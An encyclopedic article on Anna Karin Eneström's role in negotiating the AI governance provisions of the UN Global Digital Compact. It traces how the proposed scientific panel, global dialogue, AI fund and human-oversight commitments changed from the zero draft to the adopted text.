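# Anna Karin Eneström and the AI governance provisions of the UN Global Digital Compact

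## Eneström's appointment and the consultations of 2022 and 2023

The Global Digital Compact (the Compact) is a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. UN member states adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, the main outcome document of the UN Summit of the Future in New York. The last of the Compact's five objectives covers AI, and under it states promised a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Two ambassadors at a time ran the talks, and only Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden served from the first consultation to the adoption.

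Eneström is a career Swedish diplomat with a law degree from Uppsala University. According to her official biography, Sweden Abroad's *Bio Ambassador Anna Karin Eneström*, she was ambassador to Pakistan and Afghanistan, special envoy to both countries, and Sweden's representative on the EU's Political and Security Committee in Brussels. Before leading the Swedish mission to the UN, she had been the mission's legal adviser, head of its political section, and deputy chef de cabinet in the office of the President of the General Assembly. The biography dates her posting as UN ambassador from December 2019, and the United Nations' *Presentation of Credentials in 2020 with photos* records that she presented her credentials on 6 January 2020. She left at the end of September 2024, days after the summit. A photograph in The Diplomatic Society's *South Africa’s Diplomatic Leverage in a Fragmenting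 World* (2025) shows her among the envoys who presented credentials in Pretoria on 2 October 2025. The Embassy of Sweden in Pretoria's *About us* page, last updated on 30 October 2026, still lists her as head of the embassy.

### Where the Compact came from

In 2020, for the UN's 75th anniversary, member states pledged to improve digital cooperation. Secretary-General António Guterres followed up in 2021 by proposing the Compact in *Our Common Agenda*, a report on the future of international cooperation. *Global Digital Compact*, a running chronicle of the process by the internet-policy observatory Digital Watch, traces the idea back to a 2019 expert panel and a 2020 "roadmap". Guterres wanted the Compact to "outline shared principles for an open, free and secure digital future for all". He also wanted companies, civil society, academics and technical bodies to help prepare it alongside governments.

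AI was a small part of this plan. In January 2023, Eneström and Gatete (2023) listed seven key issues from the Secretary-General's report in their first roadmap for the process. "Promote regulation of artificial intelligence" came sixth, after connecting schools to the internet and protecting data.

The Compact is part of a General Assembly resolution, not a treaty, so no parliament has to ratify it. On matters outside the UN's own running, such resolutions are recommendations, and a state that ignores one breaks no law. But the Assembly has authority over the UN itself and can create UN bodies and give the Secretary-General tasks, so the Compact could lead to new institutions even though it does not legally bind governments.

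It was also uncertain whether there would be a Compact at all. In October 2023 the Assembly's President, Dennis Francis, told delegations in a letter that the Compact would become an annex to the Pact "if intergovernmentally agreed" (United Nations, 2023). Leaders could have adopted the Pact without it if the digital talks had collapsed.

### What a co-facilitator can and cannot do

Co-facilitators are ambassadors whom the President of the General Assembly picks to run a negotiation. The President usually pairs a richer country with a developing one. In the October 2023 letter, Francis paired Germany with Namibia for the Pact, Sweden with Zambia for the Compact, and the Netherlands with Jamaica for a declaration on future generations. His brief instructions to all of them were to work closely with every member state and make sure stakeholders could take part in a meaningful way.

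In practice the co-facilitators have more influence than that suggests, because they draft the text. They call the meetings, choose the outside experts and set the questions. Then they write the zero draft, the first full negotiating text. Delegations ask for deletions and additions, and the co-facilitators produce numbered revisions (Rev.1, Rev.2 and so on) that they hope more governments can accept. A delegation has to spend effort to remove a paragraph it dislikes and find allies to add something new.

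The aim is consensus, which at the UN means adoption without a vote. It does not mean that every government likes the text.

Near the end of negotiations, the co-facilitators use the silence procedure. They circulate a draft with a deadline, often a few days away or less. If no state objects by then, the draft counts as agreed; if one does, it "breaks silence" and the text is reopened. Delegations therefore never have to endorse wording that they merely tolerate, but any single government can delay agreement at the last moment. This is not strictly a veto, because the Assembly can always vote. However, a non-binding agreement depends on goodwill, and a Compact adopted over the objections of several large states would have been much less valuable.

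Co-facilitators have no power to keep a paragraph that states reject or to impose one that states do not want. This also makes it hard to tell where a sentence in their draft came from, since it may be their own idea, a suggestion from UN staff, or a compromise that delegations brought to them.

### The deep dives

Csaba Kőrösi, then President of the Assembly, appointed Eneström and Claver Gatete, Rwanda's ambassador, on 27 October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. The two first consulted governments on 30 January 2023 and met stakeholders on 3 and 10 February. They then organised eight thematic "deep dives" between 27 March and 14 June (the timeline on the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* page gives the dates). The themes were digital inclusion and connectivity, internet governance, data protection, human rights online, AI and other emerging technologies, digital trust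 and security, global digital commons, and progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.

The session on AI took place on the morning of 25 May and lasted three hours, with a session on digital trust and security that afternoon. In their invitation of 19 May, Eneström and Gatete (2023) announced two briefers, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, and a representative of Microsoft. They asked both not to speak only for their own organisations. Government delegates could each speak in the room for three minutes, while stakeholders joined remotely.

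The co-facilitators attached three guiding questions. How can governments move from principles to practical measures for AI, and align those measures with each other? How can regulators and innovators work together while protecting safety, human agency and fundamental rights? How can AI serve the Sustainable Development Goals? All three questions presuppose that some governance is needed and concern how to achieve it. None includes the possibility of a new UN body for AI.

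Informal consultations of this kind do not normally produce official summary records, so the written record consists mostly of statements that speakers published themselves. The few available from this three-hour meeting are a small sample, but they differ considerably.

The largest bloc taking part was the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries. Guevara Rodríguez (2023), speaking for the group in *Statement of the Group of 77 and China*, focused mostly on access to technology. He cited a UN estimate that AI might add $13 trillion to $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030, and argued that developing countries would miss out without better infrastructure and shared knowledge. The group wanted preferential access to advanced technologies and an end to "discriminatory restrictions". It also said the Compact could "explore the possibility" of norms and regulatory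 standards for AI that serves development, provided that developing countries had a real part in writing them and got help with capacity-building, meaning the skills and institutions to use and govern the technology.

In *Intervention by First Secretary Matthew Wong of Singapore*, Wong (2023) proposed that UN agencies help build software for testing AI systems and make it freely available worldwide. His model was AI Verify, a Singaporean toolkit that companies can use to check their own systems against accepted principles through technical tests and reviews of their procedures. He argued that common tests would also make different countries' rules easier to align. He also asked for investment in secure data exchange, arguing that small and developing states cannot build AI without access to data.

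The most far-reaching request came from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. In *Statement at the Global Digital Compact informal consultation*, its Secretary-General, Casas-Zamora (2023), warned about disinformation in elections, surveillance, and the control of AI by a few private companies. He thought unrestrained competition to develop AI put "the future of our species" at risk, and asked that the Compact consider a comprehensive, legally binding convention on AI. De Souza (2023), speaking for the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales in *Global Digital Compact Deep Dive*, said that governments' use of AI in sensitive areas of public policy was growing alarmingly.

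Guterres published his own proposals at about the same time in a United Nations policy brief, *A Global Digital Compact* (2023). According to Digital Watch's summary, he called for transparency, reliability, safety and human control in the design and use of AI. His suggested actions included a high-level advisory body on AI and more public-sector capacity to regulate the technology. He also suggested an annual Digital Cooperation Forum to follow up on states' promises across the whole Compact.

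### The issues paper of September 2023

On 1 September 2023 Eneström and Gatete sent delegations their assessment of the spring consultations. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2023), known as the issues paper, is a letter of about two pages that opens with AI. The co-facilitators wrote that they "could not have imagined" how technology would capture the public imagination during the year, which sounds sincere given what they had listed in January.

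The paragraph on AI comes much further down and is four sentences long. It describes AI as "emerging as another key issue". Participants acknowledged its benefits for productivity, the digital economy and the development goals, and saw a need for a better common understanding of its risks. Regulation, standards and guardrails "were mentioned as potential means to address some risks". Participants also emphasised a human-centric approach and transparent, equitable, risk-based ways of developing, using and governing AI.

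Elsewhere in the same letter, Eneström and Gatete reported "broad consensus" on the role of the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting open to all stakeholders, and "convergence" on the Compact's potential to promote digital trust and security. They claimed neither for AI regulation, reporting only that it had been mentioned as a possible way to address some of the risks. Promoting regulation had been a key issue in its own right in the January roadmap, but by September it was one option among several.

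The paragraph omits both the binding convention that Casas-Zamora asked for in May and the Group of 77's demand that month for access to advanced technology, although the co-facilitators covered digital skills and investment in general terms elsewhere in the letter. They proposed no new institution for AI. They came closest in two sentences about the UN system as a whole, where they warned against duplicating existing forums but saw a need to "identify and address gaps", which left room for a new AI body.

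Eneström and Gatete signed the letter jointly and described it as an assessment based on what they had heard, so its points about AI are not Eneström's own opinions or Sweden's. The two used their own judgement in choosing which points to include and how much agreement to claim for each.

Some participants objected to that selection. In October, at a session of the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto (transcribed as *Global Digital Compact And Beyond*, 2023), Emma Gibson of the Alliance for Universal Digital Rights complained that the write-up of the deep dives had left out freedom of expression and gender-based violence online. Neither phrase is in the letter. Valeria Betancourt of the Association for Progressive Communications said that civil society had not received timely information and still did not know how its contributions would be used. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's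 technology envoy, thought that no content was missing, that the remaining question was one of emphasis, and that AI already had a good place in the structure.

### What Eneström said in 2023

Eneström's public remarks that year were mostly about process. In the spring she spoke by video to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, delivering a joint statement with Gatete titled *Remarks on the ongoing process of the UN Global Digital Compact*. The statement mentions AI only in its list of deep dives. It comes closest to a view on AI when it ends with the hope that technology "serves humanity in all dimensions and does not work against it".

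Gatete had left New York to head the UN's Economic Commission for Africa in Addis Ababa, and on 10 October Francis appointed Chola Milambo, Zambia's ambassador, to replace him as Eneström's partner. A week later Eneström spoke in her own name to a working group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. In *Remarks from Ambassador Anna Karin Eneström* (Eneström, 2023), she recalled Guterres's idea that the Compact should come out of a track involving all stakeholders, and added that she could not emphasise this enough. She then stressed that the process was intergovernmental. The Secretary-General's policy brief set out the UN's perspective and proposed ways forward, she said, but it was "up to the Member States to agree what to take onboard".

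The two points are only just compatible, since stakeholders could speak at every stage but governments alone would settle the text. Jordan Carter, speaking from the floor in Kyoto a week earlier, had asked for a part in shaping the decisions as well as a chance to comment on them. This arrangement gave only the chance to comment. An AI proposal from Guterres, or from any of the May speakers from outside government, therefore needed the support of states to get into the text.

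Eneström made her most definite statement about AI on 7 December, at an UNCTAD briefing with Milambo. The source, Digital Watch's *Briefing on the Global Digital Compact* (2023), is a software-generated summary of the recording and carries a warning about its accuracy, so it can support the gist of what was said but not the wording. Maxime Stauffer, a participant, asked where AI governance fitted into the Compact. According to the summary, Eneström said that AI would run through the whole document. She also expected proposals from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, the expert group that Guterres had convened that autumn and that had just met in person for the first time. Milambo went slightly further and suggested that other areas of digital governance could be attached to a good framework for AI.

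This gave AI a larger role than the four sentences in September had, and this time the co-facilitators were describing their own plans. On 15 December Francis circulated the co-facilitators' roadmap for 2024 in a letter (United Nations, 2023). Consultations resumed on 12 February, and the zero draft followed on 1 April.

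## How the AI provisions changed during the 2024 negotiations

On 1 February 2024 Eneström addressed the ITU working group again. In *Statement by co-facilitator of Global Digital Compact, Ambassador Anna Karin Eneström*, Eneström (2024) encouraged governments and stakeholders to listen to each other during the coming consultations, but added that "the negotiation will be conducted with Member States". She said that she and Milambo would "explore ways" to keep other stakeholders engaged. She mentioned AI once, near the end. She hoped the talks would produce shared principles for spreading the gains from digital technology and controlling its dangers, and named the "rapid development" of AI as something they should cover. She delivered the statement alone but spoke as "we", for both co-facilitators, so it is not evidence of a Swedish position on AI.

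Later that month the two circulated an outline of the Compact with an empty section on AI. On 29 February, the Group of 77 (2024) asked why the section contained only a "placeholder pending ongoing discussions". Those discussions probably included the United States' negotiations in the General Assembly over an AI resolution. The group said that these negotiations should not pre-empt the Compact. A month later, the section had nine paragraphs.

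### Five versions of the text

The United Nations zero draft of 1 April already proposed a scientific panel, a dialogue and a fund, and most of the later changes narrowed them. The panel would report every six months and help develop common definitions and assessment methods. The dialogue would bring together officials from national AI safety institutes and experts from companies, universities and civil society. The fund would start in 2025 with a target of $100 million in voluntary contributions to pay for data sets, computing power and training.

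Under every draft, the panel and the dialogue would be set up through a second negotiation, so delegations were bargaining over its starting point. The President of the Assembly would appoint new co-facilitators in the following session, which ran from September 2024 to September 2025, to work out how the two should function.

| | Zero draft (1 April) | Rev.1 (15 May) | Rev.2 (26 June) | Rev.3 (11 July) | Adopted (22 September) |
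|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel: scope | "International Scientific Panel on AI" | "International Scientific Panel on AI and Emerging Technologies" | "International Scientific Panel on AI with balanced geographic representation" | "independent multi-disciplinary International Scientific Panel on AI" | "multidisciplinary Independent International Scientific Panel on AI" |
| Panel: tasks | "six-monthly reports"; "common assessment methodologies, AI definitions and taxonomies" | "reports", with no interval; the same common methods and definitions, plus "mitigation measures" | "annual reports"; "identifying knowledge gaps" | "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments"; no reporting schedule | Same as Rev.3 |
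| Dialogue | "annual global dialogue on AI governance" with experts from inside and outside government | "International Contact Group on AI Governance" for government experts, meeting annually | "Annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance that brings together Member States" | "Global Dialogue on AI Governance involving governments and all relevant stakeholders" | Same name and participants as Rev.3 |
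| AI fund | "target amount of 100 million US dollars" | "initial amount of 100 million US dollars" | Fund with no amount | No fund; "innovative financing options" | No fund; voluntary financing options |
| Human oversight | None | "effective human oversight" of digital technologies in general | Adds "robust human oversight of AI systems" | Same as Rev.2 | "robust human oversight of artificial intelligence systems" |

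Delegations gave the zero draft a first reading on 2 and 3 May. In their covering letter for Rev.1, Eneström and Milambo (2024) wrote that many delegations had found the zero draft "a solid basis" and that the revision drew on states' written and oral comments. They did not explain individual changes.

Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024) noted that two of those changes directly affected the new AI bodies. The panel would now cover emerging technologies as well as AI, and the dialogue became an International Contact Group. Under the United Nations text of Rev.1, only government experts in AI safety and governance could join the group. Everyone else would support its work from outside, through events such as ITU's AI for Good summit.

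Rev.2 reversed both changes, though it only partly reversed the one to the dialogue. It restored the dialogue's name from the April proposal but kept "Member States" as the participants, with stakeholders supplying "inputs".

They also removed the panel's work on common methods, definitions and taxonomies. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) listed this among the main changes. This was the most practical of the panel's tasks. If regulators in two countries mean different things by a "high-risk" system or an AI "incident", they cannot easily compare findings or recognise each other's tests. A shared vocabulary is also the first step towards shared rules, which may be why some governments did not want a UN panel writing one, though this motive is an inference.

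In the same draft, the aim changed from promoting "scientific consensus" to promoting "scientific understanding". A panel that reports a consensus on a danger puts pressure on governments that would rather not act, but understanding can grow even if scientists don't agree. No delegation is on record as asking for the change.

The provisions on human oversight, by contrast, became stronger. Rev.1 introduced human oversight as a general principle for digital technologies. In Rev.2 the co-facilitators added a separate commitment to "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight of AI systems", which remained in the final text. The European Union's *EU Statement* had called for AI cooperation based on trust, transparency and accountability, but these words are so common in AI policy that the overlap is weak evidence of who proposed the commitment.

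The limit to non-military uses changed in each of the first three revisions. The zero draft mentioned "non-military AI safety" in one line about standards, and Rev.1 dropped the phrase. In Rev.2 the co-facilitators applied the limit to the paragraph on safe and trustworthy AI and to three passages on cybersecurity. The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) states it only once, in the fourth paragraph, but there it restricts the whole Compact to "the non-military domain". It also drops a reference to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, from the fifth paragraph. None of the drafts defines "non-military", so it is unclear how the Compact applies to intelligence work or to an AI system that both police and armed forces use.

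Rev.3 also dropped the fund, the panel's reporting schedule and the word "annual" from the description of the dialogue. Until then, the draft had committed states to support "interoperable norms, safety standards as well as risk management". Rev.3 instead committed them to support compatible approaches by "sharing best practices and promoting common understanding". A separate paragraph still called on standards bodies to develop AI standards that uphold safety.

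Surasky (2024) argued in *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* that every change to the panel and dialogue in Rev.3 removed precision or scope. That is mostly right, but Rev.3 also reopened the dialogue to stakeholders after two drafts had limited it to governments. It also described the panel itself as "independent", whereas the earlier drafts had used the word for the panel's assessments.

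Some of the weakening is visible only in single words. The UN's role in AI governance was "central" in April, "vital" in May, "critical" in June and "important" in July. In April states would "commit to adhere" to UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, but by June they would take it into account.

### What governments asked for

The Group of 77 left the clearest record. In its February statement, delivered by Marvin Ikondere of Uganda, it asked for equal participation by all countries, a "vital leading role" for the UN, capacity-building and technology transfer for developing countries, and measurable commitments. When the co-facilitators presented Rev.1 on 16 May, the Group of 77 (2024) welcomed the inclusion of several of its key points and reserved judgement on the rest. Ikondere praised the co-facilitators for reducing more than 70 pages to 13. The longer text was presumably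 a compilation of delegations' proposals, since the zero draft was much shorter. Cutting so much gave Eneström and Milambo a great deal of say over which requests stayed in the text.

In a statement on Rev.2 posted on 1 July, the European Union (2024) looked forward to discussing the scientific panel in more detail but added, "we still do not understand the added-value of the proposed AI Fund". It feared that the fund would divert scarce money from existing programmes. Ten days later, the draft no longer included the fund. The EU's opposition very probably contributed, although others may have objected in the closed meetings. A fund was close to what developing countries had been seeking when they asked for financing.

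Denmark's *Ambassadorial-level GDC meeting on rev2* follows the EU position and adds that AI governance must be based on international law and respect for human rights. The Danish delegate said EU members were still assessing the proposed new bodies. Both statements refer to a panel on "AI and emerging technologies", the Rev.1 title that Rev.2 had just dropped.

No national statement by the United States, China or Russia on the Compact's AI paragraphs has come to light. The statements of the Group of 77 and China carry China's name and are the closest thing to a Chinese position. Surasky, writing in August, reported that the United States and China clashed over AI, that the EU was more inclined to restrictions than either, and that developing countries wanted AI treated as a global good. He also reported disagreements inside the Group of 77. His account of the talks, which were closed by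 then, is second-hand and does not connect any of these views to a particular paragraph.

Two General Assembly resolutions give indirect evidence of what Washington and Beijing wanted. The Assembly adopted both without a vote:

- Resolution 78/265, which the United States led, dates from 21 March 2024. It concerns "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development and covers only the non-military domain.
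- Resolution 78/311, which China led, dates from 1 July 2024. It concerns international cooperation on AI capacity-building.

(Surasky's post has the two sponsors the wrong way round.)

The American resolution divides the life of an AI system into eleven stages, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning", and the co-facilitators copied the whole list into Rev.3's principle on responsible technology. The non-military limit may also have come from that resolution, because delegations had already accepted it there, but this is an inference from the wording. The influence of China's resolution is harder to trace, because it came between Rev.2 and Rev.3 and the paragraphs on AI capacity-building hardly changed between those drafts.

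One commitment from resolution 78/265 does not appear in any of the Compact's three revisions. It called on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. No UN member blocked the resolution when the General Assembly adopted it in March, only weeks before the first revision. Derechos Digitales' *Joint Civil Society Statement UN General Assembly Resolution on AI*, issued shortly after the zero draft, urged governments to include the commitment in the Compact.

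### The broken silence of July 2024

In a letter of 3 June, the co-facilitators, Eneström and Milambo (2024), said they wanted consensus before the High-Level Political Forum, the UN's annual July meeting on the development goals. Rev.2 was due by 20 June and came out on 26 June. They kept 3 July free for further consultations.

On Friday 12 July they sent delegations Rev.3, dated the day before, and opened a silence procedure. The Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024) explains that delegates had 72 hours to object, under a method the Assembly first used during the COVID-19 pandemic. The deadline was 3 p.m. on Tuesday 16 July. Surasky names the EU, the Group of 77, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia among those that objected before the deadline.

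He calls the decision to try the silence procedure "diplomatically unwise". It was optimistic, since the EU had still been considering the panel at the start of the month. But both the EU and the Group of 77 had objections, and the co-facilitators had no obvious concession to make, because a concession to one side could have lost them the other's support.

An objection reopened only the passages it concerned. Veni Markovski of ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, told a mailing list on 17 July that states had contested several paragraphs on internet governance, including the one on shutdowns. According to Surasky, negotiators also reopened the sections on AI governance and on follow-up. His list of reopened paragraphs includes AI paragraphs 49 to 56, which run from the general principles to the panel and the dialogue, but not the paragraph that had replaced the fund.

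No government published its objections to the AI text, so it is unknown which governments wanted which changes. In the adopted wording on ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* page, the commitment to human oversight and the panel's tasks are the same as in Rev.3, but the word "independent" moved into the panel's official name. Either the objections to these passages were minor or they cancelled each other out.

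### Complaints about rights and secrecy

The co-facilitators had published the first three drafts but did not publish Rev.3, which outsiders read in a leaked copy. On 19 July more than 30 organisations protested in the *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), hosted by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). They included the Association for Progressive Communications and the Alliance for Universal Digital Rights, whose representatives had already complained about the process in Kyoto.

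They considered the references to human rights law too weak and too scattered. On AI, they objected that the section had lost its only mention of gender equality, which had appeared in the paragraph on technical standards and had in fact been removed in Rev.2. They wanted the Compact to follow resolution 78/265 consistently on the life cycle of AI systems, and they wanted states and companies to give up technologies incompatible with human rights. They also asked how civil society could accept the Compact's invitation to endorse a text "negotiated only among States".

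Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, who signed the brief, went further in a comment that Surasky quotes. He called the human rights section of Rev.3 "a gift to any country that seeks to evade its human rights obligations". But the main human rights commitments in Rev.3, which was unpublished, are word for word the same as in Rev.2, and its AI section still promises "full respect" for international human rights law. The comparison therefore does not support blaming Rev.3 for the problem he describes. The wording on an advisory service at the UN human rights office had already weakened in Rev.2, which took note of the office's efforts instead of supporting the Secretary-General's call for such a service, and Rev.3 changed it little.

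The complaint about secrecy is stronger, because governments were reopening the AI paragraphs and stakeholders could not comment usefully on text they were not supposed to have seen. Eneström had promised in February to look for ways to keep stakeholders engaged "throughout the process". No public reply from her or Milambo to the July brief has surfaced.

On 19 August, Vint Cerf and Carol Roach, who chaired the two leading bodies of the Internet Governance Forum (2024), wrote to thank the co-facilitators, Eneström and Milambo, for their "good faith and diligence". They supported much of Rev.3 but worried about UN digital processes running parallel to the existing ones. The letter is about internet governance and does not discuss the AI panel or dialogue, so its praise bears more on the criticism of how Eneström and Milambo behaved than on the criticism of the AI text. In July, states had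 contested some of the wording that Cerf and Roach praised.

On 22 August the UN technology envoy's office held an online session for stakeholders, where speakers had two minutes each. *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), a DNS Research Federation blog post, describes people scrambling to state a position with no real debate. The post calls it the first such session since May, though the United Nations timeline also lists one for 21 June.

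### From the fourth revision to the adoption

Governments returned to the disputed passages on 19 August, the date Veni Markovski (2024) had passed on to the mailing list in July. The co-facilitators produced Rev.4 on 27 August and opened another silence procedure with a deadline two days later. Fiona Alexander (2024) shared a leaked copy with the same list and noted that it still included the AI panel and the dialogue. The larger changes concerned the internet. For instance, Rev.4 weakened the wording on shutdowns by adding a reference to national legislation.

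It is unclear whether anyone broke silence a second time. A version dated 6 September was circulating by the middle of the month, so Rev.4 was not the final text. The Group of 77 had hoped that the report of the High-level Advisory Body on AI would inform the Compact, but the body published it on 19 September, which left delegations three days to use it.

The last threat to the Compact was unrelated to AI. At the opening of the summit on 22 September, Russia submitted an amendment to the Pact for the Future, with Belarus and North Korea among its co-sponsors (Friedrich Naumann Foundation, *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*, 2024). The amendment would have added that the UN must not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. Because the Compact was an annex to the Pact, the dispute put it at risk too.

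The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, proposed that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote.

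## The adopted AI provisions and Eneström's assessment of them

Objective 5 of the Compact, the part on AI, takes up fourteen paragraphs. The opening ones are general, and the specific promises start about a third of the way through. In the adopted United Nations text, states set themselves four aims:

- assess where AI systems are heading and promote scientific understanding of them;
- help different countries' approaches to AI governance fit together, by sharing good practice;
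- help countries, especially developing ones, to gain access to AI and to develop, use and govern it;
- promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems.

They then promised two new bodies. The Scientific Panel, an independent group of experts from different disciplines and regions, is to assess AI's impact, risks and opportunities by drawing on existing research networks. The Global Dialogue is to bring governments and stakeholders together on the margins of other UN meetings.

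The Compact contains almost nothing about how the scientific panel or the global dialogue would work. It doesn't specify the panel's size, how its members would be chosen, a budget or a timetable. States left all of this to a second negotiation under two new co-facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Those talks led to resolution 79/325 in August 2025.

### How firm the promises are

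Although the Compact is non-binding, its verbs show how much states were willing to promise. In Objective 5, states use the strongest verb, "commit", for the two new bodies and for a vague promise of "equitable and inclusive approaches" to AI. They introduce the four aims with "we will", which is still a promise, though it would be hard to prove that a government had broken it. They only "encourage" partnerships for AI training and computing power and "call on" standards bodies to work together on AI standards.

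"Request" is probably the most effective verb in the text, because when the Assembly requests something of its President or the Secretary-General, they normally do it. Objective 5 contains two requests, one for the new co-facilitators and one for a set of financing proposals. Both were due in the session that ended in September 2025, and they are the only items in Objective 5 with a deadline. Under the other objectives, states usually committed to act "by 2030".

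The AI provisions have large omissions. States did not ban or restrict any use of AI, set a level of risk at which a developer would have to stop, or require anyone to report accidents. No one checks whether governments keep their commitments, and they face no penalty if they don't. Governments are to carry out the Compact "respecting national policies and priorities", which gives each of them room to do little. The Compact does not cover military AI. Its closest reference to catastrophic risk is a line in the introduction on "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known".

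### Money, data and labels

Capacity-building takes up more of Objective 5 than any other subject. States promised to support better data sets, affordable computing power and skills in developing countries, mostly through programmes that already exist. They replaced the fund in the earlier drafts with a request that the Secretary-General develop "innovative voluntary financing options", and stressed investment by companies and philanthropists.

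States make a firmer promise on AI capacity in Objective 1, on digital divides, where they commit to develop and maintain "open artificial intelligence models" by 2030, along with open software and data. The zero draft did not mention such models in that passage. Outsiders can download and adapt an open model, which suits countries that cannot afford to train their own, but the model is hard to withdraw if it proves dangerous. Under the text, such models should be "safe and secure", "do no harm", and follow standards, best practices and applicable international laws, including those on privacy.

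The Compact covers data under a separate objective, but data matters for AI because developers train their systems on it. States asked the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, a UN body that advises on technology policy, to set up a working group on data governance. The group is to report to the Assembly by the session that ends in September 2027. Its report may cover common principles, how national data systems can work together, how to share the benefits of data, and how to move data safely across borders. This too is a mandate to discuss, and states did not agree on any rule about training data.

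The passage on AI-generated material is under Objective 3, on online safety and human rights. States call on technology companies to "continue to develop solutions" to the harms of such material, including hate speech and discrimination. They name labelling, watermarking, certificates of origin and safeguards built into a model's training. Labelling and training safeguards were added during the talks, as the United Nations zero draft mentioned neither. The passage is addressed to companies, and states did not promise to pass laws requiring these measures.

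### What the Advisory Body had proposed

While delegations were negotiating, a separate group of experts worked on many of the same questions. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* page, Guterres convened 39 people from 33 countries for twelve months from 26 October 2023. They served in a personal capacity and did not speak for governments. The group published an interim report in December 2023 and its final report on 19 September 2024, according to its press release (UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2024).

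*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, compares participation in seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, such as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. Seven rich countries belonged to all of them, and 118 countries, mostly developing ones, belonged to none. This was the main argument for governing AI through the UN, where every country has a seat.

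The report has seven recommendations. The Compact covers some of the same ground as each of them, but usually with much less detail.

| Recommendation | What the Advisory Body proposed | What states agreed in the Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Annual report, quarterly digests on development uses, extra reports when new risks emerge | Adopted in outline, with no reporting duties |
| Policy dialogue | Two meetings a year; states share serious AI incidents voluntarily and discuss the panel's reports | Adopted in outline, with no frequency, incident-sharing or link to the panel |
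| Standards exchange | A forum that keeps a register of definitions and standards for evaluating AI | Left out; a call on standards bodies to collaborate |
| Capacity development network | Linked UN-affiliated centres offering trainers, computing power and data | Weakened to partnerships and existing mechanisms |
| Global fund for AI | A fund with its own governing structure, taking money and donated resources | Weakened to a request for voluntary financing options |
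| Global AI data framework | Common principles and standards for AI training data | Left out; a working group on data governance in general |
| AI office | A small office reporting to the Secretary-General | Changed to a proposal for an office on digital technology in general |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the negotiators, because the final report came out when the text was nearly settled, so they cannot have studied and rejected most of these details. The interim report had more chance of influencing them, and the zero draft from April contains traces of it. One of the report's five guiding principles was that AI must be governed "in the public interest", a phrase that appears in both the zero draft and the adopted text. Another was that governance should be "networked" and involve many stakeholders. The co-facilitators also used the word "networked" in the zero draft, but it was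 later dropped.

The Compact mentions the Advisory Body once, where states ask that the financing options take into account its recommendation for a global fund. The body's report had only just come out, so the drafters probably knew its recommendations in advance.

The Advisory Body also considered longer-term questions that the Compact does not address. It chose a light structure for now, but wrote that AI might eventually need "harder functions", including monitoring, verification, enforcement and emergency response. It had consulted people who feared extinction and people who expected boundless benefits, and did not claim to know who was right. States agreed to review the whole Compact at a high-level meeting in the session that begins in September 2027, where they could raise these questions.

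### Eneström at the Carnegie Council

On the morning the final report came out, Eneström and Milambo joined a public panel in New York. The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a non-profit, and the United Nations University hosted the event, which the university's *Unlocking cooperation* page describes as on the record. The Carnegie Council transcript contains Eneström's fullest known public remarks on AI. She spoke as a co-facilitator, often saying "we" for herself and Milambo, and did not present her views as Sweden's.

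Eneström said she was optimistic, partly because the process had been "truly inclusive". She said the deep dives had drawn 500 to 700 participants, with civil society and companies "on equal footing with the Member States". This description is generous, since stakeholders had to join the AI session remotely and by July 2024 were relying on a leaked copy of the draft. It fits the 2023 consultations much better than the negotiations.

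She also quoted a figure from Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the head of ITU, who was on the panel. Eneström said digital tools used well could "push the implementation of the SDGs by 70 percent". Bogdan-Martin thanked her for using the number but explained it differently, saying AI could help with 70 percent of the targets under the Sustainable Development Goals. The figure therefore refers to the share of targets AI might help with, not to the speed of progress on them.

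Her most specific comments on AI governance were about the Scientific Panel. She said that the proposal, which states had not yet agreed to, built "very much" on the Advisory Body's work, and she praised the Body's contacts with the co-facilitators throughout the talks. She said the panel had to be "truly scientific and inclusive", and its discussions had to be linked to the policy decisions of governments and others. Milambo put more weight on independence and on fair representation of countries that do not yet develop AI.

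The Compact lacks the link to policy, which was the most demanding of her conditions. It describes the Panel and the Dialogue in separate clauses and does not require governments to discuss the Panel's findings. The Advisory Body had recommended that they do so, comparing this to how the UN's climate science panel informs its climate conferences. Without such a link, governments are free to ignore a scientific body's assessments, even good ones. Eneström expected "a lot of discussions" about the Panel in the Assembly, so she may have seen the link as work for the next negotiators.

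Asked about AI and the environment, she said that people discussing digital technology easily forget its climate impact because they see the advantages. She said discussion of the energy use and the "climate and environmental footprint" had to continue, and that this was why the environment was one of the Compact's 12 principles. (The adopted text has 13.) The adopted principle is weaker than the one she and Milambo first drafted. In April they wrote that digital technologies "consume substantial energy" and leave a significant carbon footprint. In the adopted version, states promise to minimise "negative environmental impacts" without naming any. The Compact never mentions AI's own energy use.

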